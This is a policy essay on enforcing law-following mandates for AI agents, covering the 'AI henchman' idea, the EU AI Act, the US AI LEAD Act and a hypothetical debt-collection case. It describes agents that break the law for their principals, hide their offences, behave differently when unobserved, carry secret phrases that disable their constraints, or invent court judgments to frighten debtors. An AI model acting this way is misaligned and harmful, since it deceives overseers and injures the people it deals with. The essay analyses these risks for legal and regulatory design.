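# Enforcing law-following mandates on the developers, deployers and unregistered operators of AI agents

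## What a law-following mandate requires and what enforcing it involves

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues goals by taking actions such as sending messages, buying goods or running programs, with little human supervision. A law-following mandate legally requires the people who build or run such agents to design them to obey a defined set of laws, even when the person giving the orders would prefer otherwise. To enforce one, a state has to settle who owes the duty, find the agents it covers, prove that somebody breached it, and then penalise the breach or stop the agent. No jurisdiction appears to have a general mandate of this kind in force in December 2026, so any account of enforcement has to rely mostly on proposals or on powers that legislators created for other AI rules.

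*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the Fordham Law Review, gives the fullest version of the proposal. It argues that an agent should be loyal to its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, only within the bounds of the law. Such an agent refuses both illegal orders and illegal means to a lawful end. For example, an agent told to recover a debt would not break into the debtor's email. The second kind of refusal may matter more in practice, because an agent given only a goal could choose illegal means without being told to.

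O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the ability of current models to read and reason about laws as written, whereas earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code. They care most about obedience to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They think the case for requiring obedience is strongest where agents exercise government power.

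O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this design with the "AI henchman", an agent that is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal on balance. A henchman has reason to avoid offences that would land its principal in court, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. It would suit a criminal better than most human accomplices do, because it has nothing to gain from a plea bargain, its operator may be able to erase its memory, and it could hide its offences even from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect demand from ordinary customers, since many people might not mind an agent that commits minor violations for them.

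Inspectors will find it hard to tell a law-following agent from a henchman because the two behave alike most of the time. A henchman also obeys when it faces a likely penalty, but for a different reason, and researchers have only begun to study that difference. Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026), adapted Tom Tyler's survey method for studying why people obey the law to nine AI models. The survey elicited the models' reported compliance, but a regulator would want more evidence, because a model's description of itself is weak evidence of what it will do when it could gain from a crime.

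### Models, systems, instances and the people behind them

A model is the trained network, in effect a very large file of numbers. A system is the model together with whatever lets it act, such as instructions, tools, memory, filters and access to accounts. A deployment is one setting in which somebody runs that system, such as a bank's complaints desk. An instance is a single running copy of the system, and one deployment may involve thousands.

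The level matters because a model can be law-following inside one system and a henchman inside another. If only an instruction in the system keeps the model from breaking the law, whoever controls the system can delete it. Testing has the same ambiguity. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that an evaluation may measure a model alone, a model built into a larger system, or a human with access to either.

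The developer trains or builds the model or agent, the deployer puts it to work or makes it available to others, and the user gives it tasks. One company can be all three. Statutes and scholars use these terms inconsistently. In the Fordham article, "deploying" roughly means making an agent available for others to use. In EU law, a deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, while a "provider" is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name. A firm that buys an agent to answer its own mail is therefore a deployer under EU law but a user in the Fordham article's terms.

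### An illegal act and a breach of the mandate

Suppose an agent chasing an unpaid invoice sends a customer a message that amounts to extortion. Deciding whether the message was illegal does not settle whether anyone breached the mandate by building, supplying or using that agent.

Requiring an AI agent to follow the law is awkward under present law, which places duties on persons, because an agent is not a person. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare telling AIs to follow the law now with telling cows or rocks to do so. They want legislatures to make agents "legal actors", which bear duties without necessarily having rights. Until a legislature does this, an agent's "illegal act" is shorthand for conduct that would probably break the law if a human did it with the required state of mind.

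Whether an agent is law-following is a question about its design. O'Keefe and colleagues consider duties that could attach to developing, possessing, deploying or using an agent, all of which apply only if the agent is a "henchman", meaning one that is not law-following. They expect even law-following agents to break the law occasionally, because it is often hard to predict how a law will apply to a given set of facts. Nobody expects perfect compliance from humans either, and legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to develop. Under one of their options for tort law, a developer would be liable if its agent was not law-following, violated a legal duty, and thereby caused harm. A claimant who proved only the violation and the harm would lose under that rule, but might still succeed with an ordinary negligence claim.

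The distinction between an unlawful act by an agent and a breach of the mandate matters in practice when agents are deployed at scale. Under a hypothetical standard, an agent passes if it acts unlawfully in no more than one task in 100,000. If a deployer runs 1,000 instances that each complete 200 tasks a day, a fully compliant agent could still commit about two unlawful acts a day. Each may injure somebody, but none of them proves a breach. Conversely, a henchman that has done nothing illegal so far, because no crime was worth the risk, may already put its developer or owner in breach, depending on how the legislature words the duty.

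Setting the tolerance at zero would not obviously be better. Participants at the 2025 workshop compared law-following design to perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they approve of, such as traffic rules. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues cites work on what would happen if regulators moved from selective enforcement of EU data protection law to automated monitoring of everything. Rules that authorities seldom apply would start to affect people in ways legislators never intended. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, argues that once AI refuses illegal orders, how the law is put into operation becomes critical. Somebody has to choose which laws to include, how to interpret them and what error rate to accept, and until they do, it is unclear what counts as a breach.

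### Enforcement before and after the event

Enforcement can happen before anyone uses a system (ex ante) or after something has gone wrong (ex post). For example, drivers need a licence before they can drive, and they can be sued after a crash.

The strictest ex ante mandate that O'Keefe and colleagues describe would forbid deploying an agent unless it achieved a minimum score on a test of law-following. For the US government, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make funding conditional on an agency proving, by a specified method, that its agents are law-following before it deploys them. Lighter mandates would require developers to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so, or to write and assess a plan for managing the risk. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives an example in which providers of coding agents would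 periodically test them for compliance with intellectual property law and publish the results.

After the fact, a court might treat the use of a henchman as automatic proof of negligence. It might also hold the principal liable for the agent's wrongs, just as the doctrine of respondeat superior makes an employer liable for an employee's. A court could award punitive damages against a reckless developer, and a statute could impose civil penalties even if nobody was harmed. Courts could also let a victim escape a contract that a henchman induced them to sign.

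O'Keefe and colleagues think these remedies are useful but insufficient where the risks are high. Detecting lawless behaviour after deployment is difficult or expensive, and becomes harder as agents get better at deception. Causation may be hard to prove, and some corporate defendants will be unable to pay. Most importantly for their argument, immunities and indemnities make lawsuits a weak deterrent for governments and officials.

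These reasons differ in scope. The immunity argument is strong for the state but does not apply to a retailer. Detection is a problem everywhere, including in ex ante testing, since an agent that can fool an investigator may also be able to fool an examiner. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves ask how anyone can be sure that an agent will be as law-abiding unobserved as it is when watched, or that no secret phrase switches off its constraints. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes building legal compliance into present-day agents as already challenging, and doubts that existing methods will scale to faster and smarter ones. On this evidence, requiring agents to pass a test before deployment is worthwhile, but it could not replace checks afterwards.

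O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, who support a mandate, argue that AI agents must be law-following if they carry out surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement or incarceration for the government. The prospect of prison and disgrace can deter a human official from obeying an unlawful order. Agents face neither, so a state that replaced officials with agents that aren't law-following would remove a check on itself while gaining a more obedient workforce.

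O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are openly unsure about private actors. They would prefer private agents to be law-following but do not go so far as to say that the law should forbid agents that are not, because police and civil courts can do much of what a ban would. The longer article says there is a clear initial case for making private developers prove that their agents respect some basic laws, but also that a badly designed approval regime could damage innovation and personal liberty. It does not decide which concern should prevail.

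The more than forty scholars at the 2025 Cambridge workshop also disagreed about whether liability rules adapted from respondeat superior, or from the related law of corporate liability, could give private deployers adequate incentives. Sceptics pointed out that developers and deployers insure themselves against third-party claims, so liability makes them more careful only if insurers price the risk accurately or actively help to reduce it. Insurance seems not to have improved security practices much in cybersecurity, which is arguably a similar field, but this is evidence by analogy, and insurers have only begun to sell policies specific to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues add that it would be unjust to hold a principal fully responsible if an agent used criminal means to carry out an innocuous command, a problem that better insurance would not solve. Few participants disputed that liability will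 deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

### The law in December 2026

The 3 August edition of the law firm Steptoe's (2026) selective tracker of US federal AI bills lists one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which concerns non-consensual intimate images. The trade outlet Forkast contrasts two proposals, Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, which is built on fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty and care towards the user), and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would require inventories, tamper-proof logs and continuous verification from new federal contractors. Neither proposal is a general law-following mandate. American enforcers can currently use ordinary criminal and tort law against the humans involved, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, though it mostly does so after the event.

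The European Union's AI Act contains no general duty to make agents obey the law, but its enforcement body, the AI Office within the European Commission, has substantial powers. It gained them in July 2026, when amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. The Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An agent that a leading AI company builds on its own model would normally be included. The Office can demand information, inspect premises, order access to a system, impose fines, and withdraw or recall a system from the market. It can use these powers only against breaches of the AI Act, so a legislator who wanted a law-following mandate could reuse the enforcement procedure but would still have to enact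 the duty.

One new prohibition comes close to such a duty for a narrow class of crimes. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaches the ban by supplying a system intended for that purpose, or one for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A single anomalous image would not be enough to show a breach. The drafters separated the illegal output from the defective design, much as a law-following mandate would have to.

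The rest of the Act takes effect in stages, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out, including the Omnibus changes.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, AI literacy, the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to designate authorities |
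| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement for general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and literacy |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems generating the sexual material described above; deadline for older generative systems to meet the rule on marking synthetic content |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) running |
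| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI embedded in regulated products (Annex I) |

The Omnibus pushed back several of these dates. Member states got an extra year to set up their sandboxes, and providers of older generative systems got four more months to meet the marking rule. The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules, the nearest thing in the Act to ex ante control of a system's design, by sixteen months for Annex III (originally due on 2 August 2026) and twelve months for Annex I (originally due a year later). The EU's stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were both running late. The delay in setting up authorities also affects the rules already in force. National market surveillance authorities gained their powers in August 2026, but the legal blog Data Protection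 Report (2026) notes that enforcement in practice can't start until a member state has set up its authority.

High-risk systems already on the market when the European Union's rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that a police force acquires in 2027 could therefore run for about three years before it has to comply, although policing is among the uses for which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are most confident that a mandate is needed.

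## Dividing duties between developers, deployers and users

Several people are usually involved in one AI agent, so a mandate has to specify what each must do. In the Fordham article, O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a sample duty for each of the four activities that a legislature could regulate. They offer these duties as building blocks that fall well short of a finished statute.

| Activity | Sample duty | What the enforcer must show about the person |
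|---|---|---|
| Developing an agent | Take reasonable care to ensure that it is law-following | Lack of reasonable care |
| Possessing an agent | Do not knowingly possess one that is not law-following, subject to exceptions | Knowledge |
| Deploying an agent | Strict liability if it is not law-following | Nothing beyond the deployment |
| Using an agent | Liability for knowingly using one that is not law-following | Knowledge |

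Developers are the easiest group to regulate in advance. There are few of them, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect them to absorb compliance costs before release more easily than ordinary users could. Developers can also fix some faults once for everybody. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents*, an analysis of the EU's AI Act, that building a safeguard against prohibited content into the model is more reliable than having every company that builds on it add its own. But a developer cannot foresee everything its model will do with other people's tools and instructions, which is a reason to require only reasonable care. Under that standard, a careful developer would not be in breach even if its agent turned out to be a henchman. Recent statutes in California and New York put heavier duties only on large developers, an approach that Gardhouse and colleagues warn may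 miss highly capable agents from smaller companies.

A ban on possession would reach someone who holds a henchman but has not yet used it, such as a gang that has stolen one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that "possessing" an agent could mean possessing its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. They point out that the law already regulates possession of digital things. Wisconsin, for example, makes it a crime to take possession of data or programs wilfully and without authorisation. However, weights alone may not determine whether an agent is law-following, since that also depends on the system around them. A customer who rents an agent over the internet, moreover, holds no weights. The sample duty leaves its exceptions blank, but they would have to cover at least the researchers and inspectors who study lawless agents in order to detect them. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn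 that if agents become very powerful, strict limits on who may possess them could create other risks.

Deployers control an agent's instructions, tools and permissions, which are what most often turn a harmless model into a harmful agent. Under strict liability, the enforcer doesn't have to investigate what the deployer knew or how well it tested the agent, and the deployer has a reason to demand evidence from the developer before buying. But strict liability is hard on small firms that rent models they can't inspect. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a legislature could limit the duty to commercial deployments, which would exempt hobbyists but not small businesses.

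Users are numerous and most cannot examine the agents they use, so strict liability would catch many innocent people. The knowledge requirement limits the duty to users who choose an agent knowing it will break the law. Because this also rewards people for not asking, a legislature might want to treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A user who gives an illegal order to a law-following agent does not breach this duty, even if the agent mistakenly obeys, but ordinary criminal and tort law would still apply to the order.

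### The AI LEAD Act

The sample duties leave open who pays when one of these people is bankrupt, abroad or only partly to blame. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, has detailed rules for these cases. It would apply product liability law to AI systems, but it would not require agents to be law-following.

Its definitions are broad, and one company can be both a developer and a deployer. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates one for their own or other people's purposes, so a shopkeeper who uses an agent to answer customers is a deployer.

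Section 101 gives a person who has suffered harm four ways to win against a developer. The claimant can show that the developer designed the system without reasonable care, that it gave inadequate instructions or warnings, that the system failed to live up to an express promise, or that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. On the last ground, the developer is liable however careful it was. The claimant must always prove that the fault caused the harm. Harm includes financial and reputational injury as well as physical damage, which matters for agents because they mostly act by sending messages, moving money and running software.

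A claimant who alleges careless design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the risk. Under section 101 of the bill, a court would have to treat a system as defective if it did not comply with an applicable product safety statute, at least for the risks that statute addresses. Compliance would count in the developer's favour but would not rule out liability. If Congress enacted a law-following mandate as a product safety statute, anyone harmed by a henchman could rely on the breach in their own lawsuit, probably without having to propose a better design.

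Section 102 makes a deployer liable as if it were the developer when it intentionally misuses the system, contrary to the system's intended use, and causes the harm, or when it makes a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function, design or manner of use. A change that only reduces risk does not count, nor does any use that the developer intended. If the developer never specified an intended use, the court infers one from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the product.

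These tests suit machine tools better than agents. Developers sell general-purpose models so that customers can write instructions and connect tools, and they anticipate nearly all such changes. A deployer who writes careless instructions has therefore not substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and section 102 does not apply. The claimant could argue that the configured agent is itself an AI system, and that the deployer is its developer under section 101 because the deployer designed it. The definition looks broad enough to support this argument, but a court would have to accept it.

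Under section 302, the court must dismiss a deployer from the lawsuit on request if the developer is a party, falls within the court's jurisdiction and can pay, and the deployer is not itself liable under section 102. If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise out of reach, the court may hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer, but would get little from a bankrupt company. If both were at fault, each pays for the portion of the harm that its own conduct caused. The bill confusingly calls this "joint and several" liability, a term that normally means the claimant can collect the whole sum from either of them.

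The stand-in rule protects victims and gives deployers a reason to buy from solvent developers whom American courts can reach. (Title IV of the bill would also require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers.) But because "deployer" includes people who use a system for themselves, the rule could leave a sole trader with a failed AI company's liabilities. A legislature that used the rule in a mandate could limit it to businesses that supply agents to others.

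Under Section 201, a developer's contract with a deployer may not waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm, and courts would not enforce such language. The same applies to the terms that either company imposes on customers. Without a rule like this, the company with more bargaining power can divide the duties as it likes. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, who had less practical control over the risk.

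The U.S. Senate bill has one large gap as a model for a law-following mandate. Liability under sections 101 and 102 requires harm, so an official who discovered an AI henchman before it harmed anyone would have no case.

### The EU's value chain

The AI Act bases its duties on the system and its intended use, so they can apply before anyone is hurt. It assigns different duties to providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. Most duties on system providers and deployers apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III.

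A company can become a provider without having built anything. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026, under which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's obligations if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
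- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A contract can allocate the obligations differently in the case of rebranding, a freedom that section 201 of the American bill would probably restrict.

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help its successor. It must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. That exception is reasonable for the maker of a simple chatbot, but the developer of a general-purpose agent might include such a statement routinely. A customer who ignored it would then take on all of a provider's duties without the original provider's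 documentation.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, would make this harder. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk from the start unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office was still working in June on guidelines about substantial modification and responsibilities along the value chain.

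Gardhouse and colleagues find the deployer's duties in Article 26 thin. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires the provider to make human oversight possible, partly by specifying measures for the deployer to take. But Gardhouse and colleagues see nothing that clearly obliges the deployer to carry out complex measures of this kind. They find this odd because the deployer is closest to what the system does.

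Agents are also hard to classify under the Act, because classification depends on an intended use and a general-purpose agent may not have a definite one. Even for AI in general, Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent. System providers need to know more about the underlying model than the Act requires its developer to disclose, and the developer can't foresee risks that arise only when others add tools and permissions. The companies that make those tools often count as neither model providers nor system providers. The Act relies on written agreements between them and the provider of the high-risk system, and doesn't require even those for free and open-source tools. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which nobody has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it.

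A law-following mandate could depart from the Act's classification by purpose and apply to any agent able to take certain actions, such as making payments or sending legal notices, whatever its supplier says it is for. It would still have to make developers and toolmakers share information with deployers, who cannot judge whether the finished agent is law-following if they know little about the model.

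### A debt-collection agent under both models

In a hypothetical case, Company A trains a general-purpose model. Company B builds a debt-collection agent on it, writes the agent's instructions, connects it to email and sells it under B's name. Company C, a chain of gyms, uses the agent to collect unpaid fees. The agent falsely tells a former member by email that a court has ruled against her and that bailiffs will come on Friday, and she pays $900 she does not owe.

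Suppose the fault lies in A's training, which rewarded the model for getting debtors to pay and so taught it that inventing judgments works. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the member has suffered a financial injury and can sue A for a careless design or a defective product. If she proves the defect, A's precautions are no defence. B and C can normally ask the court to dismiss them as deployers as long as A is in court and able to pay. If A has gone bankrupt, the court may make either of them pay instead, even the gym chain, which had no way of knowing how A trained its model.

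In the EU, the answer depends first on how the AI Act classifies the system. Annex III does not list debt collection as such, so the high-risk duties probably do not apply, whoever is at fault. The Act's ban on manipulative AI might apply, because the Commission's guidelines include systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, as O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop report. But it is uncertain whether a false threat of this kind would meet the ban's other conditions.

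Articles 25 and 26 would apply if the agent also assessed debtors' creditworthiness, which Annex III does list. B would then be the provider from the outset, because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. B would have to answer for the agent's compliance even though A caused the fault, and Article 25 would require a written agreement under which A supplies the necessary information and technical access. A has separate duties as the provider of a model, but the duty to assess and reduce risks applies only to the most capable models and covers only large-scale dangers. The AI Office would oversee A's model, while a national authority would oversee B's system.

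Suppose the fault is B's instead. B instructed the agent to mention a court judgment in every final reminder, because its staff carelessly assumed that clients would already have one. Section 102 of the American bill does not cover this mistake, because B did not intentionally misuse the model or substantially modify it, since A expected its customers to write instructions. The member's best argument is that B is the developer of the agent and designed it without reasonable care. If B had known that the statements were false, and A had ruled out deceptive uses, she could rely on intentional misuse instead. The EU's scheme is clearer, because B is the provider and the instructions are part of the system for which it is responsible. The same would be true if B had bought a finished general-purpose agent from A and turned it into a debt collector that assesses credit. As the original provider,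 A would then have had to help B comply, unless A had ruled out high-risk uses.

In the last version, A and B have done nothing unusual, but a manager at C orders the agent to frighten former members by any means that works. C is a deployer under the U.S. Senate bill. If threats are contrary to the agent's intended use, C is liable as though it had developed the agent. A and B may be liable too, since the bill covers products that are unreasonably dangerous when misused in a foreseeable way, and some creditors will foreseeably want to bully debtors. Under the AI Act, C breaches Article 26 if B's instructions for use forbade such orders. If they did not, the Act provides little basis for acting against C. In every version of the case, the member would have to rely on other law to sue, because the Act gives individuals no right to do so.

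A law-following mandate would make the most difference to this last version. The agent should have refused C's order, so the order would not excuse A or B, and the agent's obedience would be some evidence against them. One letter would not prove that the agent was a henchman. If other evidence proved it, the sample duties would make B strictly liable in all three versions, A liable only if it had been careless, and C liable only if it had known that the agent was a henchman. C could therefore comply with the mandate and still have made an unlawful threat, so a legislature has good reason to leave ordinary liability in place.

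### Where regulators place responsibility in 2026

Regulators who have to work with existing law have mostly looked to the companies that supply or run agents. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people in order to avoid liability for results the companies had caused. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he argued, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He wants to see whether product liability and consumer protection law prove insufficient before anyone writes new laws. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* calls his remarks the clearest message yet from a Trump administration official on liability for autonomous agents.

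Ferguson has been more protective of companies whose tools other people misuse. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that the FTC needed proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, not just the possibility that others would use the tool to deceive people. The FTC cancelled the order the next year, under his leadership. His positions suggest that the FTC could probably act against B and C in the debt-collection case, but leave more doubt about whether it could act against A. Developers can still come under FTC investigation. The agency has opened one into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR, and it reportedly covers incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

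Ferguson's remarks do not bind the courts or even the FTC. The FTC has sought comments on a formal policy statement about AI, but that statement concerns companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons. Zweifel-Keegan still expects Ferguson's remark that audit trails "tell the real story" to become a standard in practice. Companies would then need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, with what permissions and within what limits. In the debt-collection case, such logs would show whether the false threat began with B's instructions or C's order.

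Four British regulators work together on these questions through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and Ofcom. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, outlines how existing law applies to personal AI agents, such as Meta's Muse, which act for individual consumers. On 16 November the regulators wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers to update them on their joint work and set out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. The DRCF (2026) published the letter the same day.

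The regulators want those firms to approach them early and openly. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the complaint in the letter that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", although some firms had done better. Firms evidently won't all do so voluntarily, which is an argument for making notification before launch a legal duty. Loosemore also notes that the regulators are mainly concerned with consumers. As far as he knew, no senior figure in government had published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf.

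The Competition and Markets Authority has given more specific guidance to businesses that use agents to deal with customers, as the gym chain does. According to *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the regulator expects people to review the agents' performance regularly, including on prices, refunds and complaints, and to correct an agent's workflow promptly if it produces unlawful results. This goes further than the monitoring duty in the EU's Article 26, but it is guidance, not a new statutory duty.

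In finance, suppliers may need a licence. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports the FCA's warning that calling itself a provider does not exempt a company from needing authorisation. A law-following mandate could likewise assign duties by what a company does, so that nobody could avoid a deployer's duties by claiming only to supply technology.

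### Whether duties on the agent distract from its developer

Ferguson's complaint about treating agents as people resembles an objection raised repeatedly at the 2025 Cambridge workshop. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants worried the proposal to make agents "legal actors" with their own duties would obscure matters and possibly deflect attention from the developers. A company could blame its agent for breaking the law, and the agent would have no money or liberty to lose.

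This objection would be very strong against a statute that imposed duties only on agents, but all four sample duties in the Fordham proposal bind people. O'Keefe and colleagues also present law-following design as a complement to the liability of principals. A court judges the developer by the agent's duties, because it cannot decide whether the developer built a law-following agent without knowing what the law required of the agent.

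Duties on agents might even help the law reach developers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that hacking laws are badly suited to agents, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, applies only if a person intentionally accesses a computer, and there may be no such person if an agent breaks in without instructions. If the agent had a duty not to break in, a statute could make its developer liable when the agent breached that duty.

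The objection has more force against rules that let the agent's conduct offset the developer's. The workshop report mentions a proposal for courts to examine both and lower the developer's standard of care the more reasonably the AI had behaved. A developer would then want the court to focus on the agent's behaviour rather than on how the company had trained and tested it. Some participants also thought that fair adjudication might require giving agents procedural rights, such as counsel and appeals, which could prolong the argument about the agent even more.

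A legislature could deal with much of this when drafting the law. It could provide that an agent's breach never reduces a person's liability, that a company cannot plead its agent's autonomy as a defence, and that no contract can waive these rules. It could also define a law-following agent, without making agents legal actors, as one that reliably refuses to do what would be illegal for a human in its position. That definition is clumsier because some laws apply awkwardly to an imagined human, but the duties on A, B and C could stay the same.

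## Linking an agent's actions to a responsible person

The former gym member who paid $900 after a false threat can sue only people she can identify. The email presumably named the gym, but it may not have shown whether it came from the gym's agent or an impostor's, which company supplied the agent, or whose model the agent ran on. An agent identifier is a checkable credential that links an agent's actions to a system, a deployment or a responsible person.

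A claimant needs the defendant's name and address to serve the papers that begin a lawsuit. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that companies must file both with the state, but that American law has no similar requirement for AI agents. This gap matters more for agents that work for days without supervision than it did in mid-2025, when users still had to enter their own name and card details before an agent could buy anything.

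### Why agents are hard to identify

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A household accepts an offer to speed up its wifi. A Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model, and sends small open-source Qwen agents to examine nearby routers, while Amazon's Alexa coordinates. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist. Something that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection, and nobody admits to running it.

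Unlike a human suspect, an agent has no body that identifies it from the offence to the trial. A single conversation with it may run on chips in several data centres. Its operator can copy the weights alone or together with the instructions and memory, and the copies may then develop differently. Models from competing companies can work on the same task. Over time, an operator may replace all of an agent's original weights, instructions and memory. Some instances last only for a single job, while others may run for years. An investigator also cannot read an agent's goals from its weights, and two instances that behave alike may be pursuing different goals.

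How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean tying each action to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification means sorting AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can punish the agent itself. They think the law will need both, because the human may be bankrupt or abroad, or may have been unable in practice to foresee what the agent did. They compare punishing the wrong AI to blaming one identical twin for whatever the other does, which deters neither.

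The sample duties in the Fordham proposal bind people, so a regulator enforcing them mostly needs thin identification, which links an agent's actions to a responsible person. The regulator does not have to decide whether seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen, even to measure how often a design breaks the law, because that only requires knowing which system completed each task. Thin identification is still hard, because anyone who risks liability has a reason to make their agents difficult to trace, and starting another instance is far cheaper than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

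Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) summarises the plan. Owners would have to disclose their identities and publicly record any change of ownership. Every legally effective act would carry the A-corp's digital credential, and the A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority.

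This would help considerably with thin identification, although the owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could reach their personal assets if they had underfunded the A-corp or used it to hide fraud. The argument about thick identification is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge of an A-corp to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since a mistake could lose them money and computing power, and they expect badly organised A-corps to fail. Their simulation, in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, does not test whether A-corps would organise themselves this way.

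Other scholars doubt that the law needs a new kind of entity. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable human principals without making the system a legal subject. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a law article that considers personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. According to that article, corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question and replace. It also describes deployments with no identifiable developer or deployer, where a rule attributing conduct to humans would not help until someone found the human.

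### What an identifier can attach to

Each of the possible targets for an identifier helps an enforcer with a different task.

| Attached to | What an enforcer can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Connect similar failures in different products and approach the developer | Which of many businesses was using the model |
| System | Compare the product's behaviour with its documentation and tests | Which customer was running it |
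| Deployment | Find the business that ran the agent, and its instructions and permissions | Which task or user led to the act |
| Instance | Find the logs of one session, or stop that session alone | Who is legally responsible |
| Responsible person | Serve papers, demand records or impose a fine | Which software failed, and why |

In the debt-collection case, the enforcer would need the model identifier if the fault lay in A's training, the system identifier if it lay in the instructions B wrote, and the deployment and instance identifiers if a manager at C gave the order. With only an identifier for the person, the enforcer would know whom to fine but would have little help in proving a breach, so a useful scheme has to link several levels.

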